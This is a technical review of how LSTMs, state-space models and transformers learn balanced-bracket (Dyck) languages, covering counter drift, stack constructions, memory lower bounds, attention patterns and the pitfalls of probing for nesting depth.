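A high score alone would be weaker evidence. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained networks to separate valid strings from invalid ones, training on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing on strings of 41 to 500. One of their languages consists of n a's, then n b's, then n c's. With random invalid strings, fully trained LSTMs averaged 99 per cent, but LSTMs averaged 93 per cent even when only the final classifier was trained and the recurrent weights kept their random starting values. When the invalid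 strings differed only slightly from valid ones, such as by having a b in place of an a, the fully trained LSTMs fell to 74 per cent. Dave and colleagues attribute such failures partly to tanh, because the cell may still be counting after changes in the output have become too small for the classifier to detect.

### How the count drifts

A trained cell rarely counts in exact steps of 1. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for one symbol and subtracts 0.98 for the other. After 100 balanced pairs, the cell holds 1 instead of 0, so the network predicts one more closing bracket. Their LSTM made this kind of mistake beyond n = 256.

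El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the Dyck-1 experiment with single-unit networks and added test strings of 1,000 tokens. The ten LSTMs were almost perfect up to 100 tokens, but none got any 1,000-token string entirely right. Their first mistake came at about position 917 on average, compared with about 473 for the GRUs. One ReLU network got 4 per cent of the strings right, although ReLU networks did worse than LSTMs on average.

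They also tested strings with 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most of the LSTMs failed shortly before the end, which means their counters reached zero too early. A forget gate slightly below 1 would have this effect. If the gate is 0.999 and the steps are exactly ±1, the cell reaches only 394 after the 500 opening brackets, then returns to zero after 332 closing brackets, with 168 brackets still open. El-Naggar and colleagues found few networks with any saturated gates, so such a leak is a plausible cause.

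Shallower strings reduce this leak, because the cell loses a fraction of its current value at each step. In a long row of `( )` pairs, the same 0.999 gate pulls the balanced value down to about −0.5 and no further. The LSTMs and GRUs did better on 2,000-token strings when the nesting depth rose and fell in smaller runs. But a depth limit does not prevent drift from unequal steps. With steps of +0.99 and −0.98 and a forget gate of exactly 1, each pair adds 0.01 to the cell.

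In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023), El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde studied the simplest case, a single linear unit that computes h_t = U h_(t−1) + a for an opening bracket and h_t = U h_(t−1) + b for a closing one. For exact counting, the unit must be zero if and only if the two brackets have occurred equally often, in any order. They proved that this requires U = 1 and a = −b.

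The proof needs only a few short strings. The string `( )` must give zero, so b = −Ua. The strings `( ( ) )` and `( ) ( )` must also give zero, and equating their final values gives b − a = U(b − a). Either U = 1, as claimed, or a = b. But if a = b, then U must be −1, and the unit would wrongly return to zero after the unbalanced string `( (`.

The conditions must be met exactly, and training only approached them. Networks trained on strings of eight tokens came closer than those trained on two or four. Without a bias term, the eight-token networks averaged 96.9 per cent accuracy at 20 tokens and 92.7 per cent at 50 when they only had to decide whether opening brackets outnumbered closing ones.

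Unbounded counting matters less on short strings. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), simple RNNs trained on Dyck-1 strings of length 16 averaged 98.8 per cent accuracy at length 64. The simple RNNs of Suzgun and colleagues did far worse, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

### Why counters fail with several bracket types

The only legal closing bracket is `]` after `( [` and `)` after `[ (`. The depth is 2 in both cases, so a single counter cannot distinguish them. A separate counter for each type does not help, because both prefixes have one open round bracket and one open square bracket, and differ only in the order in which they opened.

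Better-designed counters would not solve the problem for unlimited depth. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that the number of possible counter states grows only polynomially with the length of the string, while Dyck-2 requires exponentially many. After 20 tokens, two counters that change by at most 1 per token have at most 41 × 41 = 1,681 joint values, but 20 opening brackets of two types can form 2²⁰ stacks, or about a million.

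The networks that Suzgun and colleagues trained failed in a way consistent with this. On Dyck-2, four-unit LSTMs had a median score of 31 per cent on strings of up to 50 tokens and 0.2 per cent on longer ones. On Shuffle-2, where counters are enough, the median scores were 100 and 99 per cent, respectively.

A four-unit LSTM learned to predict the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string perfectly, but this task doesn't need a stack. When only the last bracket is missing, exactly one bracket type has an unmatched opening bracket, and counting each type separately is enough to identify it.

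### Storing the stack in D slots

When nesting depth is limited to D, a recurrent network can store the stack. Hewitt and colleagues divide the LSTM's units into D slots, one for each level of the stack, with the bottom level in slot 1. Each slot has k units, one per bracket type, and an empty slot is all zeros. The LSTM's gates add and remove brackets.

At an opening bracket, the candidate contains the new bracket's code in every slot, but the input gate is 1 only at the first empty slot. The forget gate is 1 everywhere, so the existing brackets stay in place. At a closing bracket, the input gate is 0 everywhere. The forget gate is 1 at the slots below the top of the stack and 0 at the rest, which erases the top bracket.

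The output gate is 0 below the new top of the stack and 1 at and above it. The slots above the top are empty, so only the top bracket reaches the output. At the next token, the gates can use this output to locate the top slot. An opening bracket then goes in the slot above it, while a closing bracket clears the top slot.

In the running example, with D = 2, the slots change as follows:

| Position | Token | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Output |
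|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `(` | empty | `(` from slot 1 |
| 2 | `)` | empty | empty | none |
| 3 | `[` | `[` | empty | `[` from slot 1 |
| 4 | `{` | `[` | `{` | `{` from slot 2 |
| 5 | `}` | `[` | empty | `[` from slot 1 |
| 6 | `]` | empty | empty | none |

The output is enough to predict the next token because it contains the type of the bracket at the top of the stack, and that bracket's slot number is the depth. An empty output means depth 0.

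This design has no counter, and each unit only has to be on or off, so small errors in the size of a step cannot add up over the string as they do in a counting cell. A forget gate below 1 would still weaken the stored signal for a bracket that stays open for a long time, but every new bracket starts at full strength.

A simple RNN needs twice as many units. It keeps the top of the stack in slot 1, so an opening bracket moves the stack down one slot and a closing bracket moves it up. These moves require different weight matrices, but a simple RNN applies the same matrix at every token. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give it two copies of the stack space. At each step, the network computes both results, one in each copy, and the current token adds a large negative number to the unwanted copy, which sets it to zero.

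These designs use Dk units for the LSTM and 2Dk for the simple RNN. Both can be made smaller by giving each bracket type a binary code together with its complement, the same device that the depth-matching network uses in its output layer. With some extra units for reading the codes, and with the logarithm rounded up, the totals are

3D log₂ k − D for the LSTM and 6D log₂ k − 2D for the simple RNN.

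For Dyck-(20,10), the LSTM needs 140 units. A design with one unit per automaton state would need about 10¹³.

For Dyck-2, k = 2 and the formula gives 2D units, so four units are enough only for depth 2, but a sample string that Suzgun and colleagues print reaches depth 3. Their result shows that very small LSTMs fail to learn Dyck-2. It doesn't show what larger ones can do at bounded depth.

Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives, for k up to 128 and D of 3 or 5. After training on 20 million tokens, the LSTMs predicted closing brackets with an error below 0.0001, even on strings up to twice as long as those in training. For the larger languages, the training data included only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the LSTMs cannot simply have memorised an automaton. Accuracy alone does not show that they stored brackets in separate slots.

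### The least memory a recurrent network can use

No recurrent network can use much less memory than D log k. After D opening brackets there are k^D possible stacks, and the network needs a different state for each of them. For example, the prefixes `( [` and `[ [` have the same stack top, so the same tokens may follow. But after one more `]`, the first needs `)` and the second needs `]`. If both prefixes had led to the same state, the network would make the same prediction in both cases and get one of them wrong.

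If the network has m units with p bits each, it has at most 2^(mp) different states. This number must be at least k^D, so

m ≥ (D log₂ k) / p.

The bound holds no matter how complicated the update at each token is. For Dyck-(20,10), the state must have at least 44 bits in total. The construction's 140 units exceed this because it uses little of each unit's available precision. With p fixed, though, the construction's size grows at the same rate as the bound.

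This argument does not apply to the depth-matching transformer, so a width of order log k is enough. The vectors at its latest position can be identical after `( [` and `[ [` because the first bracket is still available at position 1.

### State-space models

State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network. Mamba is a well-known example. Each layer updates its state by

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t−1) + B(x_t),

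where the multiplication is separate for each entry. Unlike the gates in an LSTM, A and B depend only on the layer's current input and not on its previous state. This restriction allows the model to process a whole string in parallel during training.

Setting A = 1 and B = ±1 gives a counter. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) uses such a counter in the first layer of a two-layer model for Dyck-(k,D). The second layer has one slot for each depth. When an opening bracket arrives at depth d, the layer overwrites slot d with the bracket's type and leaves the other slots unchanged.

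Closing brackets do not erase anything. After position 5 of the running example, slot 1 contains `[` and slot 2 still contains the `{` that has just closed. The depth is now 1, so the network uses slot 1 and ignores slot 2. The depth-matching head uses the same rule, but it searches for the bracket instead of reading it from a slot. The gates in the second layer depend on the depth, which has to come from that layer's input, so the first layer must compute it. An LSTM can do everything in one layer because its gates also receive its previous output.

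The total memory is again of order D log k. Sarrof and colleagues also prove that, at finite precision, models with nonnegative gates, such as Mamba, can predict the next tokens of a regular language if and only if the language is star-free. Masked hard-attention transformers recognize the same class of languages.

Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on Dyck-(8,10) strings of up to 700 tokens. With two layers, it was almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 tokens across a range of widths. It did less well on languages that need unlimited counting, including Dyck-1, where it was perfect at the training lengths but fell behind transformers on longer strings. This difference fits the theory, since a counter for bounded depth never has to represent a large number.

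Zhou (2026), in *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, tested whether a related model, Mamba-2, learns to restore earlier values. In this task, "write" puts a 0 or 1 on a stack, "undo" removes the top value, and at "read" the model must report the current top value. A two-layer model got 98.6 per cent of sequences right at the training lengths. But accuracy fell to 41.1 per cent when Zhou tested it on eleven writes followed by ten undos, which is still within those lengths.

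Zhou attributes the failure to the model flipping the current bit at each undo instead of retrieving the previous one. That shortcut often works when undos are rare, as they were in training. But ten flips would return the model to the last bit written, which would be right about half the time if the bits were random, so flipping alone doesn't explain a score below 50 per cent. Zhou also notes that the proof for two-layer models may not cover Mamba-2, which has a more restricted update. The experiment clearly shows that the model failed to learn the stack operation, but the cause is less certain.

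More computation per token may help recurrent networks with long strings. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) trained a model that updates its state five times for each token. After training on Dyck-(30,5) strings of at most 40 tokens, it predicted about 80 per cent of tokens correctly at length 100,000. Its internal states clustered by stack depth. It generalized better than the LSTM, Mamba-2 and transformer models they compared it with, but it got about 20 per cent of tokens wrong, so it was far from tracking the stack exactly.

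### Carrying the stack forward or looking it up

Yao and colleagues compared trained transformers and LSTMs directly. The transformers had two layers and used a single number proportional to i as their positional encoding, and the LSTMs had one layer. On Dyck-(8,10), both trained on strings of up to 700 tokens and were tested on strings of up to 1,400. The smallest widths that passed each level of accuracy on closing brackets were:

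| Test accuracy | Transformer width | LSTM width |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 per cent | 20 | 40 |
| above 95 per cent | 30 | 50 |

They then tried sixteen combinations of k and D, with widths of at most 50. The transformer scored above 94 per cent on the test strings of every language. The LSTM stayed below 80 per cent for (k,D) = (32,15), (128,10) and (128,15). The formula of Hewitt and colleagues also gives the most units for these three languages, with 210, 200 and 300 respectively.

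That agreement supports the idea that the LSTMs had too little memory, but it doesn't prove that 50 units are too few. For Dyck-(8,10) the formula gives 80 units, yet a trained LSTM passed 95 per cent with 50. The lower bound for Dyck-(128,15) is 105 bits, which would fit into four 32-bit numbers. The LSTMs may have failed because training did not produce a compact enough encoding.

The widths also count memory per position, so over 1,000 tokens a two-layer transformer of width 20 produces 40,000 numbers, and later positions may need to attend to any of them. An LSTM with 40 units carries forward only 80 numbers, a cell value and an output for each unit. The LSTM's running time grows linearly with the string's length, whereas ordinary attention compares every pair of positions, so its computation grows with the square of the length. Yao and colleagues' construction also needs numerical precision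 that grows with log n, while Hewitt and colleagues' needs only fixed precision.

After position 4 of the running example, an LSTM has to hold both `[` and `{` in its state because it can't look back at position 3. A depth-matching transformer needs only the `{` at that point. When the `}` arrives, the transformer recomputes the depth and finds the `[` by attending to position 3.

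## Do trained transformers attend to the nearest unmatched open bracket?

A depth-matching head in a trained model should be easy to spot from its attention map, a grid with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. Each row would have one bright cell, in the column of the nearest unmatched open bracket. Some trained models show this pattern, but others predict closing brackets accurately without it.

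### Training with and without a start token

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on Dyck-1 to Dyck-4. For each language, they trained one version with a start token before the first bracket and one without. They did the same with LSTMs of about the same size, 1.6 million parameters.

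Their grammar has no depth limit, but the training strings had 2 to 50 tokens, so the depth in training could not exceed 25. At every position, the model had to give the complete set of brackets that could legally come next. A string counted as correct only if all these sets were right. The two test sets each had 5,000 longer strings, with 76 to 100 tokens in the first set and 102 to 126 in the second. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct strings in the first set, then in the second.

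| Model | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no start token | 100 / 98.88 | 14.52 / 0.006 | 32.62 / 5.50 | 42.94 / 9.08 |
| Transformer, start token | 100 / 100 | 93.34 / 58.82 | 93.18 / 66.88 | 93.78 / 72.38 |
| LSTM, no start token | 100 / 99.64 | 88.30 / 73.20 | 85.16 / 65.06 | 78.92 / 60.24 |
| LSTM, start token | 100 / 100 | 87.00 / 70.90 | 82.44 / 63.56 | 76.66 / 55.90 |

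(The printed 0.006 can't be an exact percentage of 5,000 strings, because one correct string would already make 0.02 per cent. It may be a fraction, in which case the true figure is 0.6 per cent. Either way, the model failed on almost every string.)

The start token hardly matters on Dyck-1, where counting is enough. With two or more bracket types, the transformer mostly fails on the shorter test strings without the token but mostly works with it. The token slightly lowers the LSTMs' scores on these languages, so it seems to help attention in particular. With the start token, the transformer beats both LSTMs on Dyck-2 to Dyck-4, except on the longer Dyck-2 strings, where the better LSTM leads by 14 points.

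The transformers without a start token also failed earlier in the string. They usually made their first mistake between positions 25 and 75, while the models with the token usually made theirs after position 80. Some of the earlier positions fall within the training lengths, so length alone can't explain the mistakes. Depth probably contributes. On Dyck-2, accuracy without the token was about 38 per cent at depth 10 and fell to zero beyond depth 20. With the token, it fell from about 94 per cent at depth 10 to about 72 per cent at depth 20.

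Oddly, the transformers did better on the longer strings as the number of bracket types rose from two to four, while the LSTMs did worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues noticed that the training set for Dyck-4, for example, also includes strings with only one, two or three bracket types. They suggest that transformers benefit from this variety and LSTMs don't. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

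Ebrahimi and colleagues think the start token helps because it lets the model represent an empty stack, as it does for the depth-matching head. The paper doesn't mention a positional encoding. If the models had none, the start token could also have supplied the reference value 1/i that a network needs to turn an average into a depth.

### Comparing attention with a stack

In the second layer of the models with a start token, attention was almost hard. Each position attended to itself, the stack top, or the start token. In `( [ ] )`, for example, the `]` attends to the `(`, as it would in the depth-matching network for next-token prediction.

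To test this on many strings, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a measure called compatibility. They run a stack algorithm alongside the network and check every closing bracket that leaves at least one bracket open. A string is compatible if at least one second-layer head puts its highest attention weight on the top of the stack each time. They skip closing brackets that empty the stack because a model without a start token has no correct position to attend to there. In the running example `( ) [ { } ]`, the only bracket checked is the `}` at position 5, which should attend to the `[` at position 3.

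The code printed in the paper is stricter than this description. It also requires each opening bracket to attend to itself, and it tests each head's attention map separately, whereas the description could be read as letting different heads succeed at different brackets.

The models with a start token were compatible on all strings at the training lengths and on most longer ones. In an attention map for `( [ ( [ ] ) ] )`, one of the four heads followed the stack throughout, and in that head the last bracket attended to the start token. Across lengths from 50 to 100 tokens, compatibility and accuracy correlated at roughly 0.9 or higher for every model with a start token.

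That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Both measures count a string as correct only if the model makes no errors on it, so both tend to fall as strings get longer. If a model gets each relevant bracket right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get 78 per cent of strings with 25 such brackets entirely right, and 61 per cent of strings with 50. Attention errors and prediction errors could both accumulate in this way, and the two measures would then correlate across lengths even if neither kind of error caused the other. Stronger evidence would be that the model predicted the wrong bracket on the same strings where its attention missed the stack top.

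On strings of 40 to 50 tokens, lengths included in its training data, the Dyck-2 model without a start token had close to perfect accuracy but almost zero compatibility. So a transformer can predict brackets very well, at least at such lengths, without a second-layer head that consistently picks out the stack top.

But a model's heads can pick out the stack top at most of the relevant brackets and still have compatibility near zero. If they did so at 80 per cent of those brackets, only 3.5 per cent of strings with 15 of them would count as compatible. The measure also covers only the second layer, and within it only the position with the highest weight.

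The experiment shows that accuracy at the training lengths isn't enough to tell which kind of attention a model has learned. The model without stack-like attention failed on longer strings, but the experiment can't establish that its attention was the cause, because adding the start token changed both the attention and whatever else the model could compute.

### Why closed pairs have to cancel

Wen and colleagues showed mathematically how a two-layer transformer could find the type of the bracket on top of the stack without attending to that bracket. Their result applies to transformers with a "minimal first layer", their term for one that passes on only each bracket's type and depth.

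The prefix `( [ ] [ ] … [ ]` needs a `)` to close its open bracket, and `{ [ ] [ ] … [ ]` needs a `}`. Adding another `[ ]` to either prefix doesn't change which closing bracket is legal, so it shouldn't change the prediction.

The last `]` attends to all the brackets before it and to itself. Let w_o and w_c be the weights it gives to an opening square bracket and to its partner, before softmax divides by the total. Let v_o and v_c be their values. One pair then contributes

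u = w_o v_o + w_c v_c.

The minimal first layer gives every copy of the pair the same vectors, so each copy contributes the same u. If everything else contributes r, the total after m pairs is r + m u.

In this architecture, layer normalization comes straight after attention, so the later steps depend only on the direction of r + m u. If u is not zero, this direction approaches that of u as m grows, whatever r is. The two prefixes then produce nearly the same output, and the network can't give the right answer to both. To work at every length, it therefore needs the contributions of a matched pair to cancel, so that u = 0, apart from any part that normalization removes anyway. The argument resembles the pumping lemma from automata theory, which also relies on repeating part of a string.

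For a pair to cancel, the values of its two brackets must point in opposite directions, and the weights must make them the same size. The values are fixed, but the weights depend on which closing bracket is doing the attending. So the ratio w_o / w_c has to be the same for every closing bracket that might attend to the pair. Since each weight is the exponential of a score, the difference between the two scores must be the same too. With **k**_o and **k**_c for the keys of the pair, and **q**_1 and **q**_2 for the queries of any two closing brackets, this gives

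(**k**_o − **k**_c) · (**q**_1 − **q**_2) = 0.

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that a two-layer transformer with a minimal first layer must satisfy it to be optimal on Dyck-(k,D). The condition restricts attention only weakly, because it links the two scores within each pair but does not constrain the pair's total attention or how that total compares with the attention on the stack top.

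### Finding the stack top with uniform attention

Uniform attention always satisfies the balance condition, because all the scores are equal and the difference within each pair is zero. The head gives every bracket the same weight, but the network can still identify the type of the bracket at the top of the stack.

In a small example of how this can work, the value vector has one entry for each bracket type. An opening bracket at depth d puts 3^d in the entry for its type, and the matching closing bracket puts −3^d there. This is possible because the first layer supplies the closing bracket's depth, which is d − 1. For the running example, the sums of these values are as follows.

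| Position | Token | Value added | Total for (round, square, curly) | Stack top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | +3 round | (3, 0, 0) | round |
| 2 | `)` | −3 round | (0, 0, 0) | none |
| 3 | `[` | +3 square | (0, 3, 0) | square |
| 4 | `{` | +9 curly | (0, 3, 9) | curly |
| 5 | `}` | −9 curly | (0, 3, 0) | square |
| 6 | `]` | −3 square | (0, 0, 0) | none |

Every closed pair has dropped out of the total. The stack top always has the largest entry, because the brackets lower in the stack add up to less than half of its value. The head outputs the total divided by i, so the type of the stack top is available to the feed-forward layer even though the row for position 5 in the attention map is flat, with 0.2 in every cell.

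The division by i again makes normalization necessary. If a normalization step divides the output vector by its norm, the entry for the stack top is always at least 0.89, however long the string is. In a related experiment, *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* compared ways of normalizing 100 two-layer transformers trained on Dyck-(8,10). On strings longer than those in training, models that normalized after attention predicted the next-token distribution better than those that normalized only before it. This is consistent with normalization offsetting the dilution, but it doesn't show that the models used uniform attention.

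The example also depends on a depth limit, since the values grow by a factor of three with each level.

### What training produces

Wen and colleagues tested whether training produces stack-like attention by freezing a minimal first layer and training the rest of the network until it converged. The models reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, but their attention patterns varied widely and were not stack-like.

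With a strictly minimal first layer, no head can be stack-like on every string. Compare `( ) [ { }` with `[ ] ( { }`. Both end in a `}` at depth 1, so the last token's query is the same, but it should attend to the `[` in the first string and the `(` in the second. Both strings contain an opening round bracket and an opening square bracket at depth 1, and their vectors don't encode which came later. Whichever type the head attends to more, it will pick the wrong bracket in one of the strings. The depth-matching head avoids this with its recency term, which needs information about position.

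So the frozen models could only learn solutions without stack-like attention. They are good evidence that such solutions are learnable, but they can't show whether training would produce one when stack-like attention is also possible. Wen and colleagues also trained both layers in the ordinary way, with and without positional encodings, and the attention again differed between random initializations. These models are a fairer test, and they are evidence against the idea that training always leads to attention on the nearest unmatched open bracket.

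A network needs perfect balance only if it has to be right at every length. For finite training data, Wen and colleagues prove that a network must be approximately balanced, and they bound how far it can deviate. The deviation builds up, so it matters more on longer strings. Suppose each closed pair leaves behind a remainder one per cent as large as the stack top's contribution, always in the same direction. After 10 pairs the total is 10 per cent of that contribution, and after 200 pairs it is twice that contribution.

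This suggests that training a model to be more balanced could improve its performance on longer strings. Wen and colleagues added a contrastive regularizer, a term in the training objective that penalizes violations of balance by comparing the network's outputs for related inputs. Models trained with this term had smaller violations and substantially higher accuracy on strings longer than those in training.

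That result supports the theory but leaves some doubt. In ordinary training, the network has to learn on its own that closed pairs make no difference. The extra term also teaches this directly, so it could have helped in ways other than by changing the balance of the second layer.

Balance and stack-like attention are also compatible. Closed pairs contribute nothing to a head with hard attention on the stack top, but a softmax head always gives them some weight. If a softmax head puts 98 per cent of its attention on the stack top at 100 tokens and divides the rest equally, the same scores give the stack top only 33 per cent at 10,000 tokens. If the closed pairs cancel, however, almost nothing besides the signal from the stack top is left in the output. At most D − 1 other brackets are open, however long the string is, so normalization can restore that signal.

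### Why the two studies found different attention

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | with and without | in the vocabulary |
| Heads per layer | 4 | 1 |
| Positional encoding | not mentioned | with and without |
| First layer | trained | frozen and minimal, or trained |
| How they judged the attention | position of the highest weight, scored for whole strings | comparison of attention maps |
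| Attention | stack-like with the start token, almost never compatible on Dyck-2 without it | different from model to model |

The start token was clearly important in the earlier experiment, but its presence doesn't guarantee stack-like attention, because the models of Wen and colleagues also had one in their vocabulary.

The number of heads affects how strong each kind of evidence is. With four heads, one can follow the stack while the others do something else, and the compatibility measure requires only one to succeed. In a model with one head per layer, if that head's attention is diffuse, there is no other head in the layer that could be finding the stack top. The varied attention maps that Wen and colleagues found are therefore harder to dismiss than a diffuse head in a model with more heads would be.

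The two methods of judging attention could also give different results for the same map. A head that puts 5 per cent of its weight on the stack top and 1 per cent on each of 95 other positions passes the compatibility test, because the stack top has the highest weight, but its attention map would look almost uniform. This difference probably doesn't explain the stack-like maps that Ebrahimi and colleagues printed, which show nearly hard attention, but it makes their compatibility scores difficult to compare with descriptions of other models.

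A single head can learn to focus almost entirely on the nearest unmatched open bracket, the stack top. In 2026, Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models with learned positional encodings, and the second layer put about 98 to 99.7 per cent of its attention on the stack top, compared with about 1.3 per cent for uniform attention. One additional run reached similar accuracy with a specialized first layer instead. Learned positional encodings let the head use recency, which may have favoured this solution, but Wen and colleagues found varied attention patterns even with positional encodings. The studies don't isolate which feature of the architecture or training makes the difference.

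### What an attention map can establish

An attention map shows where a head gets its information, but not what that information is. In the example with powers of three, the cancellation happens in the values, and the map would look the same if every value were zero. A model with a flat map may therefore still find the stack top, either through the values or in another layer.

Looking at weights one matrix at a time has a similar problem. Wen and colleagues start with a large transformer with random weights and prune it by setting some of the weights to zero. They prove that, whichever single matrix a researcher chooses to inspect, two pruned versions can be identical in that matrix and still closely approximate networks that compute different functions. The proof shows only that this can happen, and it uses networks much larger than the ones they approximate. A particular trained model may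 still be understandable, but inspecting one component may not be enough.

An attention map concentrated on the stack top is more informative than a flat one. It rules out uniform attention in that head. It also counts against the cancelling construction if the head reaches the stack top across several levels of closed brackets in one step. If the value vector contains the bracket's type, the head provides the information the network needs to predict the next closing bracket.

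Even if an attention map shows a head attending to the nearest unmatched open bracket, the network might get the same information in another way, so researchers have to intervene on the head to show whether the network's predictions depend on it. The map also doesn't show how the head found the bracket. In `( ) [ { }`, a head that matches depths attends from the `}` to the `[`, but so does a head that attends three positions back from the bracket still to be predicted. Researchers can distinguish these two rules by testing varied strings, but to show that the head compares depths, they have to examine the vectors from which it computes its queries and keys.

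## Can nesting depth and stack contents be read from a trained transformer?

To find out what a network's internal vectors contain, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from those vectors. Probes have recovered nesting depth from several trained transformers, sometimes almost perfectly. There is much less evidence on whether the brackets on the stack can be recovered, and hardly any for those below the top.

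### Training a probe for depth

The researcher runs the trained network on many strings, without changing its weights, and saves the vector **h** at every position after a chosen layer. Simple code computes the true depth at each position. The researcher then trains the probe to predict depth from **h** on some of the strings and tests it on the others.

A linear regression probe outputs a single number, **w** · **h** + b, and is trained to bring this number as close as possible to the depth. A linear classification probe computes a score of this kind for each possible depth, using separate weights, and picks the depth with the highest score. Researchers often prefer linear probes because a larger probe might itself work out the depth from other information in the vector.

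A regression probe works well only if depth increases in roughly equal steps along some direction in the network's activation space. A classification probe needs each depth to score highest in its own region, however the regions are arranged, but it can't output a depth missing from its training data.

Their scores also measure different things. Researchers often report the correlation between a regression probe's predictions and the true depths, which ignores scale. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 for depths 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly, yet all three are wrong. The regression probes of Sharma and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. On strings longer or deeper than those in training, they roughly preserved the order of the depths but not their values.

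### Checking the probe with a control task

A probe may score well because it is good at learning patterns, not because the network represents the quantity clearly. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In their control task, each word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A second probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Subtracting its score gives

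selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if a probe's selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe relied on the intended property or on spurious features. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang found that in ELMo, an early language model, part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer but substantially more selective on the second.

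*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a control task is a pure memorizer, so the task may look nothing like the real one. This is a particular problem for Dyck-2, which has only four brackets, so the control task would be a table with four entries. The vector at each position very likely still identifies the current bracket, so even a linear probe could learn the table almost perfectly. Selectivity would then be close to zero however well the depth probe worked.

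Bracket studies therefore need a different control. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) swapped whole sequences of depth labels between strings. Each sequence still rises and falls as depths do, but it now describes a different string's brackets. On Dyck-(2,10), the control probe got 24 per cent of labels right, the same as guessing from position alone, while the real probe got 100 per cent right.

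### What each hand-built network predicts

The averaging head outputs d_i/i. This is 1/3 both after `( ) [`, where the depth is 1, and after `( ( ) ( ) (`, where the depth is 2, so no probe given only that number could distinguish the two.

Adding 1/i to the vector doesn't rescue linear regression, because the depth is the ratio of the two numbers and a linear formula can't divide them. But it does rescue linear classification. Suppose the probe gives each candidate depth c the score

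c · (d_i/i) − (c²/2) · (1/i) = (c d_i − c²/2) / i.

This formula is linear in the two stored numbers, and it is largest when c equals d_i. At position 5 of `( ) [ { } ]`, where both stored numbers are 1/5, depths 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 0.1 and 0, so the probe correctly predicts depth 1. The network itself never removes the factor 1/i. But the correct depth scores only 1/(2i) higher than its nearest competitors, so a probe trained in the ordinary way might do worse at later positions.

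In the depth-matching network, normalization gives each depth its own unit vector, the same at every position. A classification probe can use these D + 1 vectors as its weights, because each has a larger dot product with itself than with any of the others. Linear regression can come close to the true depth, but it is generally not exact when D is above 2, because the vectors lie on a curve. For D = 10, the formula 6 + 5.2 (sin θ − cos θ) is within 0.8 of the true depth at every level.

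The two designs therefore differ much more under regression than under classification. A high classification score shows that the vector contains enough information to determine the depth, but the network may have stored only the average and the position.

The cancelling construction stores match bits instead of depths, but a depth probe would still do better than guessing. An opening bracket that is unmatched after j layers has at least j levels of brackets nested inside its pair, so its depth is at most D − j. A moderate score on a depth probe is therefore compatible with cancelling. A probe for the match bits would be a better test, at least in recognizers that can attend in both directions.

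### Depth probes on shuffled brackets

Shuffle-k contains every string made by interleaving k balanced strings, each with its own bracket type, while keeping the order within each string. For example, interleaving `( )` and `[ ]` can give `( [ ) ]`.

Hayakawa and Sato note that k counters are enough to recognize this language. The same continuations are legal after `( [` and `[ (`, so a network trained on Shuffle-2 does not need to store the order in which the brackets opened.

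In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer transformers with four heads on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. They treated each bracket type as a separate stack and probed for the depth of each. They also checked the probe on a network compiled from a program, whose internal workings they already knew.

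*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) lists some of the selectivities of its linear classification probes. Because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, each selectivity sets a lower limit on the real probe's accuracy and an upper limit on the control's.

| Language | Stack probed | Selectivity | Real probe, at least | Control probe, at most |
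|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 1 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Shuffle-2 | 1 | 68.7% | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| Shuffle-4 | 1 | 83.6% | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| Shuffle-6 | 2 | 85.8% | 85.8% | 14.2% |

The control score for Shuffle-6 is suspiciously low. In a string of 48 tokens with eight brackets of each type, each stack is empty at about a third of the positions if all arrangements are equally likely, and the share is higher in shorter strings. A probe that always predicted 0 would therefore score about 33 per cent, but the control scored at most 14.2 per cent.

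The method Singh describes could explain this. The control probe is trained on randomly changed labels but tested on the true ones. If every depth of 0 were relabeled as 3, for example, the probe could learn its task perfectly and still get every empty stack wrong. Drawing the labels evenly from all possible depths would also push its score below what it would get by always guessing the most common answer. Either way, subtracting the control score removes too little, so the selectivities are too high.

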